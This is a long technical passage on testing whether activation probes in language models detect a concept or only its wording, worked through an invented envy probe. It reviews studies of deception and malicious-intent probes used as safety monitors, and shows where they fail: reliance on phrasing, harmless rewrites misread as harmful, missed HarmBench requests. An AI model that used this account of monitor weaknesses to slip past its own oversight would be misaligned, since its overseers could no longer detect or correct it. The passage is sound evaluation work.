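A random split can't expose these leaks, because it spreads them evenly between the training and test sets. A grouped split keeps related examples in the same set, so that the test set differs from the training set in a chosen respect.

| What the developer keeps together | What can no longer help the probe | What still can |
|---|---|---|
| Both examples from a template | Near-copies of test examples | Stock phrases, topic and tone |
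| All examples in one setting | Vocabulary tied to that setting | Phrases the generator uses in every setting |
| All examples from one pair of prompts | Wording that those prompts encourage | The generator's general habits |
| All examples from one generator | That model's habits | Habits that several models share |

Developers who want to test on held-out prompts need to plan for this before they generate any examples. With only one positive and one negative prompt, they cannot hold one out, because the test set would contain only one class. A developer who writes four pairs of prompts can train on the examples from three pairs and test on those from the fourth.

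Matched pairs cause a problem when a developer shuffles examples individually, because one example can land in the test set and its partner in the training set. Abdelwahab and colleagues don't mention keeping pairs together in their 70/10/20 split. If they didn't keep them together, about 70% of the envy test examples, or roughly 2,150 of 3,070, had a partner in the training set with the same sentence pattern and the opposite label.

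Such overlap can lower a score as well as raise it. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) reports a probe trained on paired versions of the same example, one with a conflict and one without. With a random split, accuracy at one layer was 24%, far below chance, because many test examples closely resembled a training example with the opposite label. Keeping each pair together in the split raised it to 56%. A random split can therefore distort the choice of layer by making a layer look useless when it isn't.

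The overlap usually inflates the score when related examples tend to share a label. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) compared the two kinds of split for models that sort purchases into categories from short descriptions. The same description often appears more than once, so a random split can put copies on both sides. The random split overstated accuracy by 0.8 to 8.6 percentage points in all 24 comparisons that used trained models based on words. These were ordinary text classifiers, but the same problem can affect probes. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports less confidence in earlier probe results because several examples came from each source item, and a random split had put some of them in the training set and others in the test set.

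Grouping sometimes makes almost no difference. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) studied probes that detect errors planted in worked solutions. Keeping all versions of a problem on the same side of the train-test split changed the AUROC by at most 0.003 for each of five models. This is good evidence that the probes hadn't memorised particular problems, but it doesn't rule out their relying on a clue shared by all the planted errors, which would appear in both the training and test sets with or without grouping. The study therefore also trained probes on four types of error and tested them on a fifth, which is a closer test of whether they rely on such a clue.

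A split by topic works only if the topics are different enough. *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification* (2024) examined tests of whether two texts have the same author. Researchers had separated the training and test topics by name, but some were similar enough for information to leak between them. In the Toronto datasets, holding out music while training on the arts would be a weak test for the same reason, and holding out sports would probably be better.

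Balanced topics and a grouped split are both needed. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* describes a collection of homepages in which balancing fixed the difference in topics between the classes, but examples from the same snapshot of a page still appeared on both sides of the split. The researchers also advise against reshuffling with a fixed random seed, because the shuffle changes without warning when the dataset grows, and examples that were once in the test set can end up in training. They assign each group to a side by a fixed rule instead.

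Developers can also group examples by style. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on one language, length, tone or style at a time and tested them on the others, and none of these factors had a significant effect on accuracy. The probes are therefore unlikely to rely on any one of these factors as a shortcut. But GPT-4o wrote every example, so the test would have missed a shortcut based on a pattern that appears in GPT-4o's writing across all four tones and all four languages.

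A developer can detect that kind of habit only by using text from a second source. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) controls strictly for topic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 stories for every combination of 100 topics and 171 emotions, 205,200 in all, so the topic carries no information about the emotion. The paper still cautions that its results describe emotion as Claude presents it in fiction and may not describe emotion in naturally occurring text. To test an envy probe for this weakness, a developer could train it on one model's stories and test it on another's, with positive and negative examples in each set.

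### Text the monitored model did not write

The generator is usually a different model from the one the probe will monitor. Researchers call text that the monitored model wrote on-policy and text from any other source off-policy. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) uses both kinds. Its spam probes read a model's activations on emails that people wrote, and its dishonesty probes read a model's activations during a test of that model's own honesty.

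A model's activations depend only on the text so far, so the same conversation produces the same activations whether the model wrote the reply or a developer pasted it in. But conversations in which Llama itself lies differ from those containing a lie written by GPT-4o, because something in the context led Llama to lie. A deception probe may need to detect that, and it may be missing when Llama processes GPT-4o's lie, since the activations may then reflect little more than the statement being false.

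The problem is smaller for an envy probe that monitors users' messages, because the monitored model didn't write those either. It is greatest for probes that monitor a model's own conduct, because real examples of misconduct are scarce and developers have to get their examples elsewhere.

According to Checkervarty, Kirch and colleagues (2026) found in *The impact of off-policy training data on probe generalisation* that the effect of the method used to generate training responses "varies greatly by behaviour". The method matters most for behaviours defined by the intent behind a response rather than by its surface form. A probe for rude language might therefore do well on another model's text, while a probe for deception would be at more risk, because an honest mistake and a lie can use the same words. Kirch and colleagues also concluded that closing a gap between domains "may require substantially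 more diverse training distributions", so on-policy text alone may not be enough.

Checkervarty considers instruction-following a similar case, since it also depends on more than the surface of the reply. Probes trained on 590 examples generated with a general prompt had an average AUROC of 0.71 on the outside test sets, compared with 0.98 for probes trained on data from those sets. When the prompt included an extra paragraph describing the kinds of conversation in the tests, the AUROC rose by 0.14 to 0.18 for three of the four generators, but by only 0.03 for the fourth. The same models wrote the text both times, so much of the original shortfall came from the prompt rather than the models.

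Some evidence from a different tool also suggests that on-policy text helps. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) trains language models to interpret another model's activations, partly by predicting the text before or after a given point. With ordinary web text, they can often predict what comes next from the preceding words, without learning much about the other model's internal state. Replacing the web text with the other model's own reasoning raised the benchmark score from 0.244 to 0.274, a modest gain over three training runs.

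On-policy examples bring back the labelling problem, because the monitored model has to show the behaviour before anyone can record it. The easiest way to get a model to lie is to tell it to. Kumar's probes were trained on answers collected this way, and they scored just as highly when the model was told to lie but failed to.

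## Checking whether the probe reads wording instead of the concept

Careful generation removes only the leaks a developer has thought of, so the developer has to test whether the finished probe relies on others. The quickest checks take minutes, and the slowest require new text with new labels.

| Check | What it takes | Worrying result |
|---|---|---|
| Word-count classifier on the same split | Minutes, and no language model | It does nearly as well as the probe |
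| Probe on the averaged input embeddings | One more training run | It does nearly as well as the probe |
| Shuffled labels | A few more training runs | Accuracy stays above chance |
| Edits that keep the form and change the meaning | New text and new labels | The probe's verdict stays the same |
| Texts that share vocabulary but differ in the concept | New text written for the purpose | Both kinds get similar scores |

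### Counting words

A word-count classifier uses only how often each word occurs in a passage. If it does nearly as well as the probe on the same test passages, the probe's high score is no evidence that the probe detects anything beyond vocabulary.

The usual version is called TF-IDF, for term frequency–inverse document frequency. It gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection. In its simplest form,

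weight = count in the passage × ln(number of passages / number of passages containing the word)

Suppose a collection has 10,000 passages and "promotion" appears in 100 of them. In a passage that contains it twice, the word gets a weight of 2 × ln(100) = 9.2. If "the" appears in 9,900 passages, two uses of it get a weight of only 0.02. A linear classifier then takes these weights as input, as a probe takes activations. It has to train and test on the same passages as the probe, or the comparison means little.

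*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only insofar as it beats two baselines: always guessing the most common label, and a classifier based on the text. The text classifier uses single words, pairs of neighbouring words, and features such as length and the number of commas. The paper reports the probe's accuracy at its best layer minus that of the stronger baseline. This difference can overstate the probe's advantage if the developer picks the best layer on the test set, because the highest of thirty or so noisy scores is usually partly due to luck.

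*From Encoding to Generation* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and West, 2026) avoided that problem by choosing the layer on training data alone. Its probe sorted short, human-written descriptions of situations into ten emotions and was right on 63.6% of held-out descriptions, far above the 10% expected by chance. But TF-IDF, which uses only weighted word counts, reached 54.6%, so the model's computation added only 9 points. That is still about 72 of the 800 test descriptions, too many to attribute to chance. Some descriptions nearly name the emotion, such as one in the "grateful" class that contains "thankful".

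The gap was even smaller for Wang and colleagues, whose probes for malicious requests scored above 98% on held-out data but failed on HarmBench. They trained Naive Bayes classifiers on the same data. These classifiers add up how typical each word or short phrase is of each class, and their accuracy ranged from 84% to 100%, mostly above 95%. Running this check first would have shown that the held-out test was easy to pass without detecting malice.

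If the word-count classifier scores poorly, individual words and stock phrases can't explain the probe's score, but tone or sentence structure still might.

### Probing the input embeddings

Before a model's first layer, each token has a fixed vector called its input embedding. The embedding of "promotion" is the same in every passage. If a developer averages the embeddings of all N tokens in a passage and trains a linear probe on the average, the probe computes

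z = b + (w·e₁ + w·e₂ + … + w·e_N) / N

where eᵢ is the embedding of token i and w·eᵢ is its weighted sum. Every token in the vocabulary contributes a fixed amount, whatever surrounds it, and the order of the tokens makes no difference. The probe is therefore a word-count classifier too. Unlike TF-IDF, it can handle words that were absent from training, because words with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings.

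Abdelwahab and colleagues ran this check on Llama-3-8B. The averaged input embeddings alone gave 87% accuracy for ambition, only 5 points below their last-token probe on the final layer. Most of that probe's accuracy was therefore possible without any of the model's layers. They had removed every pair containing "ambit" or "aspir", so the word "ambition" can't be responsible, and other vocabulary must have differed between the classes. They compare the result to a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, and note that averaging stops working in longer texts, where most words are unrelated to the concept.

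Using only the last token's input embedding gave accuracy close to chance. This doesn't rule out that the probe relies on wording, because the last token of a passage is often a full stop, whose input embedding contains no information about ambition. A developer should therefore average the input embeddings across the passage for this check, even if their probe normally uses the last token.

A probe can still rely on wording even when none of the test words appear in its training set. In *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, Leung (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 1B to tell positive adjectives from negative ones in fixed sentence templates. None of the sentiment words in the 48 test prompts appeared in the 144 training prompts. Accuracy on the input embeddings was still 100%, because words like "glorious" and "wonderful" have similar embeddings, so a probe trained on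 one can classify the other.

A high score on the embeddings shows that vocabulary is enough to pass the test. A probe on layer 15 might use something other than vocabulary, but this check can't show whether it does.

### Why shuffled labels miss a leak

When Abdelwahab and colleagues randomised the training labels, accuracy fell to about 50% at every layer of every model. The same data passed this shuffled-label check even though vocabulary alone gave 87% accuracy. Both results are correct, because the check tests for a problem other than reliance on vocabulary.

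Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced such controls to find out whether probes for parts of speech relied on grammar encoded in a model's vectors or had simply learned the task themselves. They built a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and keeping it for every occurrence, so that "table" might always count as a past-tense verb. Grammar is no help with such labels. A probe has to identify the word and memorise its label. They then defined

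selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe and a small neural network looked equally good on the first layer of ELMo, an older language model, until Hewitt and Liang computed this difference.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

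The neural network could memorise random labels almost as well as it could predict real ones, so its 97.3% said little about ELMo.

Because each word keeps its random label, this control measures how accurate a probe could be by looking up words. Developers of concept probes usually use a simpler control, giving each passage a random label. This leaves no rule to learn, so even a probe that memorises every training label will be right on about half of new passages. A fall to 50% confirms that the original accuracy came from a real link between activations and labels. But that link could still be a leak, because shuffling the labels breaks leaks as well as the link to the concept.

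The invented rule that flags a forced smile, a tightened jaw or a lingering glance shows how this happens. It flags 78 of 100 envy passages and 6 of 100 others, for an accuracy of 86%. When the labels are shuffled, about 42 of the 84 flagged passages fall under each label, and accuracy drops to about 50%. A perfect envy probe's accuracy would also drop to about 50%, so this check can't distinguish it from a rule that doesn't detect envy.

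*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the target property. That goes too far when the labels leak. In Leung's sentiment experiment, selectivity peaked at 0.73 even though the input embeddings alone were enough for perfect accuracy. (A selectivity of 0.73 also implies a control accuracy of 0.27 or less, well below the expected 0.5, so a developer should average over many shuffles.)

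Shrinking the probe also can't show whether it detects the concept or the wording. Abdelwahab and colleagues compressed the activations to 40 numbers, and their ambition probes on three layers of Llama-3-8B were still at least 75% accurate. They take this as evidence that the information is in the activations, since such a small probe can't memorise much. But a probe that small could still learn to recognise a few stock phrases.

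Researchers also disagree about what control tasks measure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) applied the part-of-speech control task to a method that probes a model through prompts. The method scored 74.48% on the random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison. Other experiments in the paper suggested otherwise. The paper therefore questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for learning random labels.

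Shuffling labels can test whether a probe relies only on an unintended cue, if the developer identifies that cue first. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which of a model's internal states, taken from its written reasoning, would lead to a correct answer when copied into a run without the reasoning. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. The researchers shuffled the labels only among states at the same position, which preserved the link between position and success, and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other, so they must have been using something besides position.

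For the stock gestures, the developer would shuffle labels separately among the 84 passages that contain one and the 116 that don't. The first group would still have 78 envy labels and the second 22. A control probe that learned only to detect the gestures would score 86% on these shuffled labels, instead of 50%. The invented envy probe was right on 193 of 200 passages, or 96.5%, so detecting gestures would leave about 10 points of its accuracy unexplained. Those points could come from detecting envy or from a leak the developer hasn't identified.

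### Keeping the form and changing the meaning

The checks so far show what a probe could rely on. Editing the test passages shows what changes its verdict. In this invented pair, one word removes the envy and leaves the rest of the sentence alone:

- Nadia couldn't look at Ben's car without wishing it were hers.
- Nadia couldn't look at Ben's car without wishing it were cleaner.

If the probe flags both, it is responding to something they share.

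Wang and colleagues made edits of this kind on a large scale. They trained probes to distinguish harmful instructions, taken from collections such as AdvBench, from ordinary ones, taken from a general set called Alpaca. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful instructions with harmless content but the same grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". For Gemma-3-4b-it, accuracy fell from 99.0% on the original data to 24.4% on the rewrites. Since every rewrite was harmless, the probe was wrongly classifying about three-quarters of them as harmful.

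They next asked GPT-4o to paraphrase the harmless rewrites, keeping the meaning and changing the phrasing. Accuracy recovered.

| Model | Original AdvBench data | Harmless rewrites | Rewrites after paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b-it | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The rewrites and their paraphrases were both harmless, so most of the change in the probe's classifications must have come from the change in phrasing. Wang and colleagues describe this as reliance on instructional patterns.

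The probes also relied on individual words. The XSTest collection includes harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process" (a process is a running program). The probes flagged between 40% and 80% of these prompts as malicious, a false positive rate that would make a monitor useless to a programmer.

The evidence that phrasing drives these probes is strong, but it has two limitations. First, the rewrites are sometimes odd, so some errors may come from text unlike anything in either training class. The replacements were meant to sound like the original words, and the prompt's own example turns "launder money" into "lauder clothes", which isn't English. Second, the recovery after paraphrase is hard to interpret because every paraphrased text was harmless. A probe that labeled all unfamiliar phrasing harmless would get a perfect score on them. That possibility fits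 the results on HarmBench, where the probes labeled most of the malicious requests harmless.

A fuller test edits in both directions. One set of edits removes envy from positive passages with as few changes as possible, and another rewords the positives thoroughly while keeping the envy. The first exposes false alarms and the second exposes misses. Someone has to check the labels of both sets, because a small edit can easily leave some envy behind. (Nadia might want Ben's car to be cleaner because she is about to borrow it, or because she can't bear to see him waste it.)

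### Using the same words for both classes

Developers can also delete the words that best predict the label and check how well the probe still performs. *The Illusion of Intent*, a paper on the website of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), did this with probes for malicious intent. Their AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 across several models, and the paper concludes that the probes relied heavily on surface features.

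An AUROC below 0.10 means that the probe scores a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one less than 10% of the time. If the deletions had removed everything that distinguished the two classes, malicious and harmless prompts would have scored alike and the AUROC would have been about 0.5. Reversing the sign of every score would raise the AUROC above 0.90, so the activations still separated the two classes very well, but the probe's scores put them in the wrong order.

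Deleting words could reverse a probe's ranking if the deletion list is incomplete. Suppose, as an invented example, that a probe adds up alarming words, and that malicious prompts contain five and harmless ones contain one. If the list covers all five but misses the milder word in the harmless prompts, the harmless prompts now score higher. A result like this would support the paper's claim that the probes depended on vocabulary, but not the further claim that the models' activations contain nothing else about intent. An AUROC of 0.90 after reversing the ranking wouldn't show that the activations do contain something else about intent, because the remaining difference could be another artefact, such as gaps left by the deletions.

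Deleting words can also remove the concept. A request for instructions to build a bomb may no longer be malicious without the word "bomb", which would make its "malicious" label wrong. *The Illusion of Intent* therefore includes a second test, in which malicious and harmless prompts share vocabulary but differ in intent, and reports that this test exposed further weaknesses in standard probes.

An envy test can go further and use exactly the same words in both members of a pair:

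- Mia was glad to leave the party and wished she had Zoe's flat.
- Mia wished to leave the party and was glad she had Zoe's flat.

Mia probably envies Zoe in the first sentence, while in the second she seems to have the use of Zoe's flat and is pleased about it. Because the sentences contain the same words, any classifier that counts single words gives them the same score, and so does a probe on the averaged input embeddings. Over a test set of such pairs, both would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5. A probe that does much better must be using information about how the words are arranged. A classifier that counts pairs of neighbouring words might still learn to associate "wished she" with envy, so the sentence pairs need varied constructions.

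Negation offers a systematic way to build such a test. Leung replaced plain sentiment with sentiment that depended on both an adjective and the presence of "not":

| | Without "not" | With "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Wonderful | Positive | Negative |
| Terrible | Negative | Positive |

Each adjective appears equally often under both labels, and so does "not". No single word predicts anything, and no weighted sum of word counts can get all four cases right. To see why, let p, q and n be the weights of "wonderful", "terrible" and "not", and let c stand for everything else in the sentence. The two positive cases require

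p + c > 0 and q + n + c > 0

and the two negative cases require

q + c < 0 and p + n + c < 0

Adding the first two gives p + q + n + 2c > 0, and adding the last two gives p + q + n + 2c < 0. These can't both be true, so no such weights exist. Averaging the words instead of adding them doesn't change the conclusion.

As expected from the algebra, the probe on the input embeddings was right on exactly half of the 64 held-out prompts. Accuracy then rose unevenly through the layers, reaching 73% at layer 4 and 100% at layer 8. The model had to combine the adjective with "not" before a linear probe could find the answer, so this 100% shows that the model had combined them, which the 100% for plain sentiment did not show. Leung adds that the rise shows where this probe can read the combined meaning, and that finding which parts of the model compute it would require altering the activations.

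The same design works for envy if the passage fixes the circumstances. Suppose a colleague gets a promotion that Dana wanted:

| | Without "not" | With "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Bitter | Dana was bitter about it. (Envy) | Dana was not bitter about it. (No envy) |
| Happy | Dana was happy about it. (No envy) | Dana was not happy about it. (Envy) |

A developer would need many adjectives and circumstances, and should keep some of the test adjectives out of the training data. Even then, the test would rule out only single words as an explanation, so a probe for displeasure would pass as easily as a probe for envy.

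### What a strong word baseline leaves open

Defenders of probes can fairly reply to the word-count comparison that two classifiers can reach the same score using different features. For example, if one person recognises a friend by her face and another by her coat, they will agree on most days.

Comparing the probe's errors with those of a word-count classifier can help show whether the probe relies on wording. Suppose, with invented figures again, that the classifier catches 92 of the 100 envy passages and wrongly flags 6 of the 100 unrelated ones. Its F1 is 0.93, close to the envy probe's 0.96. The classifier makes 14 errors and the probe makes 7, so the probe is right on at least half of the passages that the classifier gets wrong. The probe must therefore use something that the classifier lacks, though that could be a subtler feature of the wording. If the two sets of errors were unrelated,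 they would share about 0.5 errors on average. If all seven of the probe's errors are among the classifier's 14, the developer has reason to suspect that both rely on the same words. But ambiguous or mislabelled passages would also cause shared errors, so someone should read the passages that both get wrong.

Another reply is that words are a legitimate part of some concepts. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) found that a word classifier using only TF-IDF had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 for toxicity and for jailbreaking (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). Slurs are part of what makes a message toxic, so a probe that responds to them is partly detecting toxicity. For sentiment, the word classifier reached only 0.83, compared with 0.97 for a method that transfers probes between models. The paper attributes the gap to sarcasm and phrases such as "not bad". It also warns that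 standard tests overstate the word classifier's robustness, so a good result for toxicity doesn't make a list of slurs an adequate monitor. Envy is probably closer to sentiment, because it depends on who has an advantage and how someone else feels about it.

The most important disagreement is over whether the fault lies in the training data or in probing itself. In Wang and colleagues' data, phrasing and harm went together, so weights that detect phrasing could fit the data about as well as weights that detect harm. Wang and colleagues argue that the problem is inherent to probing. They tested two more classifiers on Gemma-3-4b-it, logistic regression and a small neural network. Like the original classifier, both scored 99.0% on the original data and about 23% to 30% on the rewrites. But all three were trained on the same data, so the same result would be expected if the data were at fault.

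The paper's results also suggest that the models had better information than the probes used. Three models, asked directly whether a request was safe, answered correctly on 96.5% to 100% of prompts in each of four datasets. However, those were the original prompts, and a model that judged requests by their alarming words could have done equally well on them. Asking the models about the harmless rewrites would have been a better test.

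The probe's design may also affect how much it relies on wording. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes that monitor a text as it unfolds often flag harmless prompts containing sensitive biological terms. It addresses this by requiring evidence from several parts of the text, so that one alarming word isn't enough for the probe to flag it. The paper also found that probes could keep an AUROC of up to 0.9885 on models trained to use ciphers that replace individual characters. A word-count classifier trained on ordinary text would recognise almost nothing in such messages. The probes evidently don't need the written words, but the model may decode them internally, and the probes may respond to the decoded words.

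A direct way to test whether the training data causes the false alarms is to add harmless rewrites to the training negatives, then test the probe on rewrites of a collection left out of training. If false alarms fall sharply, the activations contained the information the probe needed, but the original examples didn't train the probe to use it. *The Illusion of Intent* reports a similar small pilot, in which probes trained on contrasting pairs did substantially better than standard ones when malicious and harmless prompts shared the same vocabulary. More varied training data may therefore fix much of the problem, but a small pilot is weak evidence for relying on a probe as a monitor.

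## Testing the probe against closely related concepts

A probe that passes every check on wording may still respond to the wrong meaning. The invented envy probe, for example, flags 60% of passages about sibling concepts (those in the same broader category as envy, such as jealousy and resentment). Someone who assumed that every flagged passage was about envy would often be wrong.

### How a probe learns the broader category

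If the negative examples are all unrelated to the concept, a probe can separate the training classes by detecting displeasure at another person. Jealousy and resentment also involve this displeasure, but neither appears in the training data, so training doesn't penalize the probe for relying on it.

A toy example with three activations instead of 4,096 shows how large the effect can be. All its numbers are invented.

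| Passage | Displeasure at someone | Wish for what they have | Fear of losing someone to a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envy | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Jealousy | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Unrelated | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose training chooses the weights that leave the widest gap between the envy and unrelated passages. A support vector machine, a common linear classifier, does this, and logistic regression comes close when the classes separate cleanly. The weights are then 3, 1 and 0. The envy passage scores 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10, the unrelated passage scores 0, and the threshold is halfway between them, at 5. The jealousy passage, which was not in the training data, scores 9, so the probe flags it as envy with a score almost as high as the envy passage's.

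This happens because displeasure is the larger difference. If displeasure were 1 in both emotional passages and the wish were 3 in the envy passage, the same method would give the jealousy passage a score of only 1.

Real models may be closer to the first case. Nava and Wyart (2026) observe in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* that words close together in WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific, tend to appear near each other in text. They prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, the strongest directions of variation in word vectors separate broad categories, and weaker ones separate finer categories. For organisms, one direction separates animals from plants, and weaker ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They found this pattern in vectors from word2vec, an older method for making word vectors,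 and in the vectors Gemma 2B uses to choose its next token.

The activations for emotions also have a few dominant directions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) computed a vector for each of 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by averaging the activations over stories about that emotion and subtracting the average over all the emotions. The direction of greatest variation ran roughly from unpleasant to pleasant and accounted for 26% of the variance. The next ran roughly from calm to intense and accounted for 15%. Sadness and grief had similar vectors, as did fear and anxiety. Envy and jealousy are both unpleasant, so their vectors probably have a good deal in common too, although they could still differ along the directions that make up the other 59% of the variance.

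### What sibling passages do to the score

The table shows the invented probe's results on the same 100 envy passages with three different sets of 100 negatives.

| Negatives | False positives | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 unrelated | 2 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 50 unrelated, 50 sibling | 31 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| 100 sibling | 60 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

Recall is 0.95 in every row because the positives don't change. With only sibling negatives, F1 is 0.75, not far above the 0.67 a probe would get by flagging everything.

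The overall false positive rate is the average of the rates for each kind of negative, weighted by how common that kind is:

overall rate = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + …

Here s is the share of the negatives that belong to one kind, and r is the share of that kind that the probe flags. For the mixed set, the rate is 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.31. When positives and negatives are equally numerous, F1 follows directly:

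F1 = 2 × recall / (1 + recall + overall false positive rate)

The invented probe would therefore meet a pass mark of 0.85 as long as siblings made up no more than about 45% of the negatives. A developer could change whether the probe passes by changing the mix. The rate for each kind of negative doesn't depend on the mix, so reporting those rates separately is more useful. A user can then combine them in the proportions they expect to meet, though precision will also depend on how rare envy is.

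The same weighted average applies to AUROC, so a large number of easy negatives can also hide a poor result on siblings. A separate AUROC for envy against siblings also helps the developer decide what to do next. The counts of 95 envy passages and 60 sibling passages above the threshold are consistent with any AUROC from 0.38 to 0.97. If the AUROC is near 0.97, the probe ranks envy above its siblings, and a higher threshold would remove most of the false alarms. If it is near 0.5, no threshold will help much, and the developer has to retrain the probe.

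### Choosing and writing the test passages

A developer can start from a taxonomy such as WordNet or a psychologist's list of emotions, and write down the target's parent, siblings and children. For envy, the parent might be displeasure at another person. The siblings would include jealousy and resentment, and the children would be kinds of envy, such as envy of someone's money or talent. The developer can also get candidates from the monitored model. Sofroniew and colleagues sorted their 171 vectors into ten clusters of similar emotions, and a developer could use the other concepts in envy's cluster.

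The developer can find confusions that no taxonomy would suggest by running the probe on a large amount of ordinary text and reading the highest-scoring passages that don't show envy. *Probing the Probes* (2025) did something similar with image models. The false positives suggested that a probe for buildings relied on sky, and a probe for cars had apparently learned to associate cars with roads and buildings. The study then trained a second probe on the false positives and removed its direction from the first, which tended to give a clearer picture of the intended concept.

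The most confusing negatives may come from outside the category. In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2025) told four language models that a category had a made-up property, such as that birds are "daxable", and asked whether something else, such as a robin, had it too. Half of the non-members were those most similar to the category and half were the least similar. On a similarity measure derived from human judgments, a bee (0.92) was more similar to birds than a penguin was (0.82). The models answered correctly for 79% to 90% of pairs, and similarity explained many of the errors. The parts of the activations responsible for the answers reflected both category membership and similarity.

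Admiration and ambition are useful negatives for testing an envy probe because they also involve noticing what someone else has. Splitting the negatives between close and distant concepts, as Rodriguez and colleagues did, lets researchers compare the probe's error rates on the two groups.

These invented examples reuse the same few characters and the same café.

| Kind of passage | Example | Envy |
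|---|---|---|
| Sibling only | Rosa's husband laughed at the barista's jokes again, and she wondered why he came here so often. | No |
| Sibling and target | Rosa's husband laughed at the barista's jokes again. She was afraid of losing him, and she hated not being that funny. | Yes |
| Parent only | Rosa was cross with the barista, who had got her order wrong again. | No |
| Child | The barista sang as he worked, and Rosa wished bitterly that the voice were hers. | Yes |
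| Similar, outside the category | The barista sang as he worked, and Rosa asked him admiringly where he had trained. | No |

Errors on the child passages would show that the probe is too narrow. It might, for instance, detect envy of someone's promotion but not envy of someone's voice. Most other errors show that the probe is too broad. The passages with both jealousy and envy matter most after retraining, because the probe may have learned to treat any sign of jealousy as evidence against envy.

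Each passage also needs a label for every concept in the test, because a passage written to show jealousy may show envy too.

### A table of probes and concepts

A table with a row for each probe and a column for each kind of passage can show which concepts a probe confuses, which a single F1 score can't. In this invented example, the bottom row is for a probe for the parent concept, trained with envy, jealousy and resentment all counted as positives.

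| Probe | Envy passages flagged | Jealousy | Resentment | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envy | 95% | 84% | 72% | 2% |
| Jealousy | 70% | 94% | 58% | 2% |
| Resentment | 66% | 61% | 96% | 3% |
| Any of the three | 94% | 95% | 93% | 2% |

(The envy probe's 60% on siblings is an average over equal numbers of jealousy and resentment passages and two milder cases, wounded pride at 52% and gloating at 32%.)

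The parent probe is a useful comparison because it can't tell the three emotions apart. The envy probe's results for jealousy are not far below the parent probe's, so the envy probe has learned only a little about what distinguishes envy from jealousy. All three specific probes would seem excellent to a reader who looked only at the diagonal, where each probe is tested on its own concept.

The expected results in the other cells depend on whether the concepts exclude one another. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) used this kind of table for concepts with several alternative values, such as a text's subject area. If a text about science can't also be about another subject, a good science probe should do worse than chance at finding that other subject, and about as well as chance on an independent concept such as sentiment. Probes on two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, showed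 this pattern. Envy and jealousy can occur together, so it would be a bad sign if an envy probe did worse than chance at finding jealousy in natural text.

*Don't Ask* (2026) shows how much the off-diagonal cells, which pair different concepts, can matter. It compared language models' numerical ratings of their own states with probes for those states. In one Llama model, the focus rating had an association of 0.03 with the focus probe, 0.43 with the interest probe and 0.67 with the wellbeing probe. Across 32 combinations of model and concept, a rating's association with its own concept's probe was on average weaker than its strongest association with another concept's probe. A study that compared the focus rating with only the wellbeing probe would have found a strong link and could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

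### Retraining with hard negatives

If a probe doesn't distinguish between closely related concepts, the usual fix is to add hard negatives, which are negative examples chosen because they resemble the positives. In the toy example, adding examples of jealousy to the negatives changes the probe's weights considerably.

| Training examples | Weights for displeasure, wish and fear | Threshold | Envy only | Jealousy only | Both |
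|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envy against unrelated | 3, 1, 0 | 5 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Jealousy added as a negative | 0.3, 1, −0.9 | 0.95 | 1.9 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Passages with both added as positives | 0, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The probe in the second row rejects jealousy, but partly by counting fear of a rival as evidence against envy. A passage with both emotions scores 1.0, barely above the threshold, so slight variation would push many such passages below it. Adding passages with both emotions to the positive examples removes the negative weight on fear of a rival, and the probe then relies only on the wish for what someone else has.

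This greater precision makes the probe more sensitive to noise. The gap between the classes is about 3.2 with unrelated negatives, 1.4 when jealousy is added to them, and 1.0 in the last row. If activations vary randomly by the same amount in each case, the last probe will misclassify more envy passages than the first. Recall can therefore fall after retraining even if nothing has gone wrong.

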